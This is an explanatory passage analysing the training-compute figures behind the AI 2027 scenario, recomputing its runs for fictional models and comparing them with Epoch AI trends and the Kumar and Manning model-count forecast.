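# Training-compute assumptions in AI 2027 and other 2025 forecasts of rapid AI progress

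## What a training run is and how its computing is counted

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of AI that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It covers mid-2025 to the end of 2026 in steps of several months, then goes month by month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. At the start of 2027 those systems can do most of a research engineer's job. In October a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the newest system, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the race ending the systems outdo humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the project after leaving that company in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote the content with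 Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. In November 2025 the team added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median guesses were somewhat later.

AI 2027 needs figures for computing because it divides AI progress into two parts, more computing and better algorithms, and credits each with about half. Its projections for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, including the growth of training runs. The starting point is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2×10^25 operations. The later figures are 10^27 for OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025 and 10^28 for what its new data centers could train next. AI 2027 describes 10^28 as a thousand times GPT-4's figure, but it is 500 times 2×10^25. Errors of a factor of two are easy to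 make in this subject, and most of them come from how people count.

### Operations, speeds and stages

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the computing that went into a model is usually measured by its total FLOP. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

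Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, in amounts approaching the whole public internet. Post-training then makes the model usable. Part of it teaches the model to follow instructions, and a growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that led to success.

Companies do this work on specialized chips. The reference chip of the period is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Since companies own a mixture of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement that supports the scenario's numbers, lists Nvidia's later B200 at 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, so one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

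No cluster reaches its theoretical speed during training, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. The share of that speed a run achieves is its utilization. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that 30 to 50% is typical for large runs. An earlier guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models. Dean uses 40% for the leading company's overall growth in computing, 30% for its yearly budgets, and, for 2024 in particular, 35% in pretraining and 20% in post-training.

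### The formula, worked for GPT-4

With those terms in hand, the computing that goes into a run is a speed multiplied by a time:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

According to unofficial reports, GPT-4 was trained on 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about three months. Nvidia rates the H100, the A100's successor, at three times the A100's 16-bit throughput, so an A100 runs at about 0.3×10^15 FLOP/s. A cluster of 25,000 A100s has a theoretical total of 7.5×10^18 FLOP/s and delivers 3×10^18 at 40% utilization. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 2.3×10^25 FLOP. With 20,000 chips it is 1.9×10^25. Both round to the 2×10^25 that the scenario uses, and Epoch AI, also working from hardware and duration, estimates 2.1×10^25.

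The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. For a 90-day run at the usual 30 to 50% utilization, estimates for GPT-4 range from 1.4×10^25 operations (20,000 chips at 30%) to 2.9×10^25 (25,000 chips at 50%). A longer run would raise these totals, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the duration as 90 to 100 days.

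Training compute can also be estimated by counting arithmetic operations, without using information about the chips. Each time a model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), it performs about two operations for every parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published enough information to use it, because it does not require a guess about utilization. Using it for GPT-4 would require the sizes of the model and its training data, which OpenAI has not published.

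### Three counting choices

A chip can store each number in 16 bits (FP16) or 8 bits (FP8). Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip processes them faster. The *H100* page in the University of Tübingen's cluster documentation lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both figures assume "sparsity", a feature that Nvidia says doubles the standard rate by exploiting a particular pattern in the network. Ordinary training runs do not get that benefit, so the relevant rates are half as high, about 1×10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 and 2×10^15 in FP8.

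If 100,000 H100s train a model for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run comes to 3.5×10^26 FLOP in FP16 or 6.9×10^26 in FP8, with the same chips, electricity and bill. Halving an H100 total in FP8 makes it comparable with one in FP16. Dean states his figures in FP16, but for the run he expects by early 2027 he gives both 2×10^28 in FP16 and 4×10^28 in FP8. Counting in H100e avoids this conversion, because he defines the unit by a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers, and for an H100 that product is about 15,800 in either format (990 × 16 or 1,979 × 8).

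The doubled total may not mean twice as much training. Training a given model on the same data takes the same number of operations in either format, but finishes sooner in FP8. A developer who uses the time saved to train a larger model does perform twice as many operations, though each is less precise. Epoch AI's database does not adjust for format. The FP16 figure is fairer for comparisons with GPT-4, since the A100 has no FP8 mode. Nvidia advertises the H100 in FP8 as six times faster than the A100 in FP16, and the change of format accounts for a factor of two of that gain. Lee therefore used 16-bit speeds to calculate how many GPT-4s a modern data center could train.

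A training run's compute can be counted with or without post-training. The choice hardly mattered in the GPT-4 era, when post-training was a small addition, but it matters now. Dean guesses that OpenAI in 2024 did one pretraining run of about 3×10^26 FLOP, using 100,000 H100s for four months, and ran reinforcement learning on the same number of chips for two and a half months. At his 20% utilization, the reinforcement learning comes to about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, which adds more than 40% to the total. He expects post-training to take 60% of training compute in 2026. If he is right, counting pretraining alone will give well under half the total for the same model.

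Epoch AI's database records a model's training compute together with that of any pretrained model it was built on, but puts finetuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. Which column post-training goes in therefore depends on how the developer described it.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute in the usual way, as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes failed runs, experiments, generating artificial training data, and serving customers. The same formula can also count all of a company's computing over a period, and forecasts of the company's growth often start from that total. Dean puts OpenAI's average use in 2024 at 250,000 H100s. At 30% utilization over a year, that comes to about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times his figure for the single pretraining run.

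The table shows the effect of these choices by counting his estimates for OpenAI in 2024 in different ways. The FP8 column is the FP16 column doubled.

| What the figure covers | FP16 | FP8, same chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 3×10^26 | 6×10^26 |
| That run plus post-training | 4.3×10^26 | 8.6×10^26 |
| All training in the year (40% of the budget) | 1×10^27 | 2×10^27 |
| All computing in the year | 2.5×10^27 | 5×10^27 |

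The largest entry is 17 times the smallest, yet either could loosely be called "OpenAI's 2024 training compute". A forecast of 10^27 FLOP for a 2025 model would look like a threefold increase over the top left cell but a decrease from the bottom row.

### Why most of the figures are outsiders' estimates

Estimating the computing used in a training run takes little arithmetic when the developer publishes the inputs. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that it had trained the large version of its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI needed only to assume 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization to estimate the total at 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The leading companies no longer disclose this much, and Epoch AI describes its inputs for GPT-4 as "secondhand reporting".

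GPT-4 is typical in this respect. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but its table uses a total announced by the developer for only one of them, Inflection-2. For some of the others, mostly models whose developers published their size and training data, the analysts could count operations. They needed other evidence for the many closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

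Sometimes the something else is a building. To estimate the run behind GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, Epoch AI combined satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona with a third party's estimate, and arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiply the two low ends and you get 3.6 million chip-days. The two high ends give 16.5 million. (Both inputs are unlikely to sit at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is somewhat narrower than that.)

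When analysts cannot estimate training compute more directly, they infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve for each benchmark relating compute to score, and uses the curves to estimate the compute that a closed model's scores would imply. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known totals that it had left out of the fit, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 operations, while the true total was 1.0×10^24.

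I would not lean on score-based figures to test a compute forecast.

Estimating a training run's computing from the model's test scores gives too high a figure if the company has found a better algorithm, because the same amount of computing then produces a higher score. For that reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much computing they use while answering.

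Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence band to each entry in its database. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the kind of estimate that typically falls in the widest band. That band looks too wide if the reported chips and dates are right, since the formula then gives the total to within a factor of about two, and the doubt is mostly about the reports. For newer closed models, the inputs are guesses. An entry of 2×10^26 marked "Likely" could describe a run the size of GPT-4's or one twice as large as the 10^27 that AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's public model in late 2025.

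## How AI 2027 arrives at its training runs

The training figures in the scenario come from the supplement in which Dean works down from the world's chip factories to a single model. He estimates how much AI computing exists worldwide, what share of it the leading company can use, and how much of that share the company puts into training. Chip speed, utilization and time then turn a number of chips into a number of operations:

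training compute = world stock (H100e) × company's share × portion used for training × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

The world stock has the best evidence behind it. The portion used for training has the least, and Dean says so.

### The world's stock of chips

Dean estimates the stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projects 100 million for December 2027, which is growth of about 2.25x a year. He gets that rate by combining two trends. Each year, chips do about 1.35 times as much work per unit of area as the year before, and factories produce about 1.65 times as much chip area.

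| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| New computing (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The third row is the product of the first two. In 2025, for example, 1.22 × 9M gives 11M H100e of new chips. He assumes that chips last roughly four years, so the stock ends up a little below the running total. Retiring old chips has little effect because production grows so fast. Factories would make 60M of the final 100M H100e in the last year.

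The 1.35x is Epoch AI's historical trend, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's product line. He projects that the Rubin chip, which follows the B200, will reach 6×10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, six times the speed of the H100. Because Rubin would also be about 2.4 times the size of an H100, performance per unit of area would improve 2.5x over three years, or about 1.35x a year. The Rubin figure was a guess when he wrote, based on a 1.2x larger chip, a 1.7x gain from a newer manufacturing process and 1.1x from everything else. Those factors multiply to 2.24x, slightly short of the 2.4x improvement over the B200 that he uses.

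Dean estimates production by looking for the bottleneck. AI chips need processed silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory built from stacked chips), and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to that memory. Wafers are plentiful. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of AI chips. Dean expects wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when production growth would fall to about 1.25x a year.

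Until then, packaging and memory limit how fast chip production can grow. Capacity for both reportedly grew 2.5x in 2024, but TSMC was planning to expand packaging by only 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix, the leading memory maker, was projecting that demand would grow at the same rate. Dean thinks both companies will beat their plans and expand at 2x a year. He then divides by 1.2, because each generation of chips is harder to make, and arrives at 1.65x. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his production forecast is close to what the manufacturers had already announced, which makes this the least speculative step in the chain.

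Very little of the compute growth in AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up the supply of compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain's systems help design chips in 2027, so Dean raises that year's performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Across 25M H100-sized chips, this adds 5M H100e to a stock of 100M.

### The leading company's share

For this step Dean assumes that OpenAI will be the leading company, though he adds that the projection could stand for any of the top one to three. OpenAI owned few chips and rented from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Dean infers from reports of OpenAI's costs that it had an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, and he guesses that the number had reached 460,000 by December, about 5% of the world's stock. For the end of 2027 he projects a share of 20% in one part of the forecast and 15 to 20% in another.

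The world's stock of computing grows roughly tenfold in those three years and the company's share of it grows about fourfold, so the company's computing grows about 40 times. That is 3.4x per year, the product of 2.25x from growth in the world stock and 1.5x from the rising share.

Dean bases his estimates of chip ownership in 2025 on the spending that the largest buyers had announced. Microsoft had announced $80 billion. He assumes that 70% of it goes to AI servers, up from 55% the year before, and that an H100e costs $23,000, which gives 2.4M H100e. The same method gives 2.2M each for Google and Amazon, 1.6M for Meta and 1.3M for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

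Those five purchases total 9.7M of the 11M H100e that he expects the world to produce in 2025, which would leave only 1.3M for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else. In 2024, by his own figures, the same five companies took 3.25M out of 5M. Either his estimate of 2025 purchases is too high or his estimate of production is too low.

The shares for 2026 and 2027 are Dean's judgment. He expects smaller American users to fall from 23% of the world's AI computing to 11%, and the rest of the world outside China from 18% to 11%, because the leading developers can pay more. He assumes Google will use 90% of its chips to develop advanced AI, up from about 30%. He expects the leading company to start building its own data centers in late 2026 and spend about $90 billion on them, which would buy about 6% of the world's computing.

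Dean adjusts the 3.4x yearly growth in computing for the falling price per unit and gets spending growth of about 2.4x a year. In his table of costs and revenues, the leading company's computing costs rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, while its revenue rises from $4 billion to $14 billion, $45 billion and $140 billion. The spending figures are approximate, since another of his tables gives $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. By December 2027, the leading company's chips need about 10 GW of power, and AI worldwide needs about 60 GW.

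### How the company divides its computing

A company with 4M H100e trains any one model on only some of them. Dean divides the leading company's computing among uses that include synthetic data (training material that models produce themselves) and research automation (running AI systems that do research).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing in use (H100e) | 250K | 1M | 4M | 7M | 15M |
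| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| *Pretraining's part of training runs* | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5% |

Dean checks the 2024 column against the little public data available. He calculates that if about 30% of OpenAI's chips served customers, they could have handled about 2 trillion tokens a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that this output tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled, and that users sent in an equal amount of text, which also gives about 2 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but he chose both multipliers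 himself.

The 40% for training has weaker support. Dean considers it consistent with the pretraining run and the reinforcement learning that he attributes to OpenAI in 2024, but those add up to 650,000 chip-months. Forty percent of 250,000 chips over a year is 1.2 million chip-months, so the two runs use only a little over half of the allocation. Smaller models and abandoned runs could account for the rest, but he does not break it down.

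The split changes from 2027, when AI systems do much of OpenBrain's research and this large automated workforce needs computing to test its ideas. Experiments grow from 6% to 35% of the total. Running the automated researchers takes only 6%, because Dean thinks additional researchers would have no computing left for experiments. The training share halves, but the company has so many more chips that training still gets between 6×10^27 and 8×10^27 FLOP in every quarter of 2027. Dean holds it there partly because other uses take priority and partly for security, since spreading training over more sites means copying the model's weights, the file of its parameters, to more places.

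AI 2027's compute forecast moves nearly all training compute to post-training in 2027. It predicts no large pretraining run that year, which the leading AI company spends improving a model it pretrained in 2026. The scenario's March 2027 chapter is consistent with this, describing three huge data centers where copies of Agent-2 generate data and two more that update the weights.

### The five runs, recomputed

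Dean combines these pieces in a table that gives the training period and total training compute for each of OpenBrain's models. The first six columns below are his. The last two apply the formula to his inputs at 30% and 40% utilization, counting the first and last months of each period in full.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Portion on training | Dean's total (FLOP) | Recomputed, 30% | Recomputed, 40% |
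|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 | 2.0×10^27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4×10^27 | 4.1×10^27 | 5.4×10^27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2×10^28 | 1.8×10^28 | 2.4×10^28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1×10^28 | 1.1×10^28 | 1.5×10^28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1×10^28 | 1.1×10^28 | 1.5×10^28 |

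For Agent-1, 9% of 18M H100-equivalents is 1.62M, and 40% of that is 648,000. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, they deliver 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s. July to February is 243 days, or 21 million seconds, so the total is 4.1×10^27 FLOP. The same calculation also gives Dean's rounded figures for Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

Agent-0's inputs give 1.5×10^27, half again as much as the 10^27 in the table. The most likely explanation is that the stock of 10M is the estimate for March 2025, near the end of the training period. Dean's figure for December 2024, when he estimates OpenAI was using 460,000 H100e, gives 1.2×10^27, which rounds to the table's 10^27. The mismatch matters mainly because it affects the apparent rate of growth. Agent-1 uses four times as much compute as Agent-0 according to his rounded totals, but 2.7 times as much according to his inputs.

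The recomputation also shows that he used 30% utilization here, since none of his other figures reproduces the table of runs. In replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, under the name romeo, he used 40%, which gives the rule of thumb that one H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP a month. By that rule, he wrote, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units (about 500,000 H100e) should be able to train a model with 2×10^27 FLOP in four months. Anyone who takes a chip count from his chart of the company's growth and applies the 40% printed beside it will get totals a third higher than those in his table.

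Breaking the growth into its factors shows where the large numbers come from. On the recomputed figures, Agent-2 takes twelve times as much computing as Agent-0:

- the world stock is 3.8 times as large;
- the company's share is 2.3 times as large, at 14% instead of 6%;
- training takes 1.5 times as long, a full year instead of eight months;
- the portion that goes to training is slightly smaller, a factor of 0.9.

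If the company's share stayed at 6%, Agent-2's training run would come to 7.8×10^27 FLOP, less than half of Dean's figure, even if the world's factories produced exactly what he expects. The rising share deserves the most scrutiny because the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence for the world stock.

The headline growth rate of 3.4x a year is an average over three years, and Dean puts more of the growth early. Average use quadruples in 2025 and again in 2026, then grows 2.7x in 2027. Steady growth of 3.4x a year from 460,000 H100e in December 2024 would give the company about 3.9M H100e at the midpoint of Agent-2's training, compared with 5.3M from the inputs in the table. With steady growth, Agent-2's training would use about 1.3×10^28 FLOP. The steady path and the table agree again by late 2027, so the faster start affects Agent-1 and Agent-2 but hardly changes Agent-4's compute.

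### What the totals count

Each total counts all the compute the company uses for training during the period, both pretraining and post-training, and assigns it to a single model. The totals exclude the compute for generating synthetic data, although a model like Agent-2 would depend on that data. In 2026, generating it would take another 8×10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the year's compute budget.

AI 2027's compute inputs also do not describe a single job on a single cluster. Agent-0's training gets 240,000 H100e for eight months, and Agent-2's gets an average of 1.9M H100e for a year. Dean believes that OpenAI's largest well-connected cluster in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s. He doubts that the company could have pretrained on more than that at once, but he expects it to try spreading its largest runs over two or three data centers.

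The plus signs in the table mark training that continues from an earlier model. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add about 10^28 FLOP of training to the model that OpenBrain pretrained in 2026. Agent-4's total training compute, counted from the start of Agent-2, is about 4×10^28 FLOP, only a small part of which is pretraining.

### The pretraining budgets inside the totals

Outside estimates of real models often cover little more than pretraining, so the fair comparison is with the pretraining part of Dean's compute budget. He does not publish that total, but it follows from his percentages. For 2025, 10^28 FLOP of compute × 40% for training × 50% for pretraining gives 2×10^27 FLOP. For 2026, 4×10^28 × 40% × 40% gives 6.4×10^27 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for every year, with the four quarters of 2027 added together. All figures are in FP16.

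| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 2.5×10^27 | 1×10^28 | 4×10^28 | 1.15×10^29 |
| Training runs | 1×10^27 | 4×10^27 | 1.6×10^28 | 2.7×10^28 |
| Pretraining | 6×10^26 | 2×10^27 | 6.4×10^27 | 1.9×10^27 |
| Post-training | 4×10^26 | 2×10^27 | 9.6×10^27 | 2.5×10^28 |

Pretraining compute peaks in 2026 and falls by more than two-thirds in 2027, while the company's total compute almost triples. Post-training compute overtakes pretraining compute in 2026 and is about thirteen times as large by 2027.

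These budgets cover a whole year, so they are upper limits on any one pretraining run within it. The 2024 budget is 6×10^26 FLOP, and the single run Dean describes uses half of it, 3×10^26. If the largest run kept using half of each year's budget, it would use about 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and 3×10^27 in 2026. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would fit his model comfortably, although the table of runs has Agent-1 at 4×10^27. A run of 2×10^28 in 2026 would be three times the pretraining budget for the year.

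Even the smaller estimates imply using many chips at once. If the company spent its whole 2026 pretraining budget on one four-month run, the same length as the 2024 run he describes, it would need about 2M H100e at 30% utilization, which is half of all the compute it has in use that year.

### The story's two numbers

The main text of AI 2027 gives only two training-compute figures for OpenBrain, 10^27 FLOP for Agent-0 and 10^28 FLOP for a model that the new data centers could train. The supplement lists no model at 10^28 FLOP, with Agent-1 at 4×10^27 and Agent-2 at 2×10^28.

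The explanation is that 10^28 FLOP is the capacity of OpenBrain's whole data center network for a single run. The story's notes put the network at 2.5M H100e and the run at 150 days. At 30% utilization that comes to 9.7×10^27 FLOP, but only if every chip works on the one model. If training gets 40% of the chips, as Dean assumes, a 10^28 FLOP run would take 386 days. The story also has 2.5M H100e in place by late 2025, while Dean's inputs for Agent-1 average 1.62M between July 2025 and February 2026. In the story's notes, the network at least doubles through 2026, which agrees with the 5.3M H100e he assumes for Agent-2.

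The story's mistaken "thousand times" GPT-4 is probably the figure for Agent-2, since Dean calculates that ratio in a note, using Agent-2's 2×10^28 FLOP. To guess Agent-2's size, he multiplies an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by the square root of 1,000. That gives 6.3 trillion, and he settles on 10 trillion. The mistake does not appear in a graphic on the scenario's website, which shows Agent-1 instead, at 4×10^27 FLOP, 200 times GPT-4.

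The supplement's dates suggest that OpenBrain passes 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2026, about a year later than the story implies. In his comments, romeo agreed with a reader who had argued that planned data centers would allow at most 10^28 FLOP in FP16 by then, and he placed an early version of Agent-2 at that figure in late 2026.

### What Dean calls informed

Dean labels each part of the supplement by how confident he is in it. He marks the sections on chip production, the distribution of chips among companies and industry metrics as "uncertain but informed", and the section on how the company divides its computing as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The table of training runs is in the industry metrics section but takes its training percentages from the best-guess section, so it is labeled with more confidence than the percentages it depends on. In his summary, Dean is more careful.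 He describes production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, and everything after them, including the training runs, as "far more conditional" on the scenario's rapid progress.

The claim of independence holds for production but is harder to accept for distribution. Dean justifies the leading company's growing share partly by its revenue, which he expects to reach a yearly rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Revenue on that scale requires products that companies will buy in place of workers. Dean also expects the company's AI systems to help design its chips in 2027.

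Support for the revenue figures comes from the research company FutureSearch, which studied how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to get from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. That time had been shrinking, and four years would be a record but in line with the trend. When a LessWrong reader questioned the $140 billion for 2027, romeo replied that the scenario was a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely story, and that it was on the faster side of what the team expected. He thought $140 billion might even be conservative given the AI systems in the story, but agreed that it would be a poor median forecast without assuming those systems.

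The caveats matter more for the later models. Agent-0 had been in training for six months when Dean published, so his figure for it is mostly an estimate of the present. Agent-1 depends on chips that companies had already announced they would buy, and on a modest rise in one company's share of the world's computing. Agent-2 requires that company to have 14% of the world's computing and train for a year. Agent-3 and Agent-4 also depend on AI systems having taken over much of the research. The forecasters later reviewed the first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and judged the growth in computing "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run.

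## What other forecasts and past trends implied for 2026 and 2027

AI 2027's training runs grow about as fast as other forecasters of the time expected, but they start from a level roughly three to four times higher. Training compute rises fivefold in 13 months, from 4×10^27 FLOP for Agent-1 in February 2026 to 2×10^28 FLOP for Agent-2 in March 2027. Training compute for the largest published language models has grown at almost exactly that pace since 2020.

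### Five times a year, from where?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It fits a line to the models that ranked among the five largest at release. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same rate, a doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute grows slightly more slowly in wider samples of models, for which Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for expectations, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

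The starting point affects these forecasts more than the growth rate does. The table extends growth of 5x a year from three models. GPT-4 is the one most people had in mind in early 2025. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 2×10^26 FLOP, based on the middle of Epoch AI's range of chips and days and 30% utilization. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

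| Starting model | Size and release | February 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25, March 2023 | 2.3×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2×10^26, February 2025 | 1.0×10^27 | 5.7×10^27 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26, July 2025 | 1.3×10^27 | 7.3×10^27 |
| *AI 2027* | | *Agent-1: 4×10^27* | *Agent-2: 2×10^28* |

Agent-2 is only about 1.5 times above the trend when the trend starts from GPT-4, but 2.7 to 3.5 times above it when the trend starts from the largest runs of 2025. Even growth of 6x a year from Grok 4 reaches only about 1×10^28 FLOP by March 2027. The results differ because GPT-4 was unusually large for its date and later models were slow to exceed its training compute. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is right, the training compute of OpenAI's largest models grew by about 3.2x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

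Agent-2 arrives seven to ten months before the trend from the 2025 models reaches its size. Much of that lead exists because Dean's totals include all the compute the company uses for training during the period. The single pretraining runs that his compute budgets would allow, about 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and 3×10^27 in 2026, are on or below the trend.

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which Epoch AI published within two months of AI 2027's release, also projects training compute. In its median scenario, the cost of the largest training cluster grows about 3x a year to $200 billion in 2030, computing per dollar improves by 1.3x a year, and training runs get about 13% longer each year. Together these roughly continue the historical growth in training compute, reported as 4.6x a year. In this scenario, the first model trained with more than 10^28 FLOP appears in 2028.

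Two other scenarios give dates on either side of that one. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits the largest cluster to $30 billion, and the first such model appears in 2029. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and the model appears in 2027. Agent-2, twice that size in the first quarter of 2027, is therefore at or beyond the fast end of what Epoch AI considered plausible. Epoch AI initially used a higher median cluster cost of $300 billion, but cut it after estimating how much power all the projected models would need.

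### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators also had reason to want such projections, since the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many models would pass that and higher thresholds by 2028. It was published in the same month as AI 2027 and used AI 2027's compute supplement.

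Their method has three steps. First, they project that the total compute used for AI will grow by a median of 4.1x a year. That rate is a weighted average of Dean's 3.4x for the leading company, which gets three quarters of the weight, and the 6.3x annual growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database from 2017 to 2023. Next, they allocate 40% of AI compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards, which is close to Dean's figures. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

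The last step requires assuming what share of the total the largest model uses. That share had varied from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022, so Kumar and Manning draw it at random between 5% and 50%, with a middle value of about 16%. They run the model 1,000 times and report the median and a 90% interval.

They report only model counts, but their inputs allow a rough estimate of the largest run's compute. The last column below starts from their total of 1.35×10^26 FLOP for 2023, applies the 4.1x growth and the lower training portion after 2026, and assigns 16% of the result to the largest model.

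| By the end of | Models above 10^27 FLOP | Models above 10^28 FLOP | Largest run, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 4×10^26 |
| 2026 | 2 (0–5) | 0 | 1.5×10^27 |
| 2027 | 10 (1–20) | 0 | 4.5×10^27 |
| 2028 | 27 (9–56) | 3 (0–8) | 1.9×10^28 |

A run the size of Agent-2 therefore arrives in 2028, at least nine months later than in AI 2027. The upper end of the 90% interval for 2027 is zero models above 10^28. Changing the assumptions does not bring the run much closer. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises the upper end to two models, but the median for 2027 is still zero.

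Kumar and Manning's forecast uses largely Dean's inputs but differs this much from his because they start from models that have been published and measured, while he starts from chips. By his figures, the world had an average of about 3M H100e in 2023, enough for 2.8×10^28 FLOP over the year at 30% utilization. The models in Kumar and Manning's data account for about half a percent of that, while Agent-2 alone gets 5% of the world's computing for a year (14% times 36%). Much of the world's computing serves customers and runs recommendation systems, so the half percent understates what developers could have put into a single model, but it shows how far Dean's method departs from what they had been doing.

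The forecast is weak independent evidence about the growth of total compute because it takes most of its growth rate from Dean. It is better evidence about how much of that compute goes to one model, because that part comes from historical data. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. However, they had fitted the method to those same years, so the check is only limited evidence of its accuracy for 2027.

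### The machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when each started operating.

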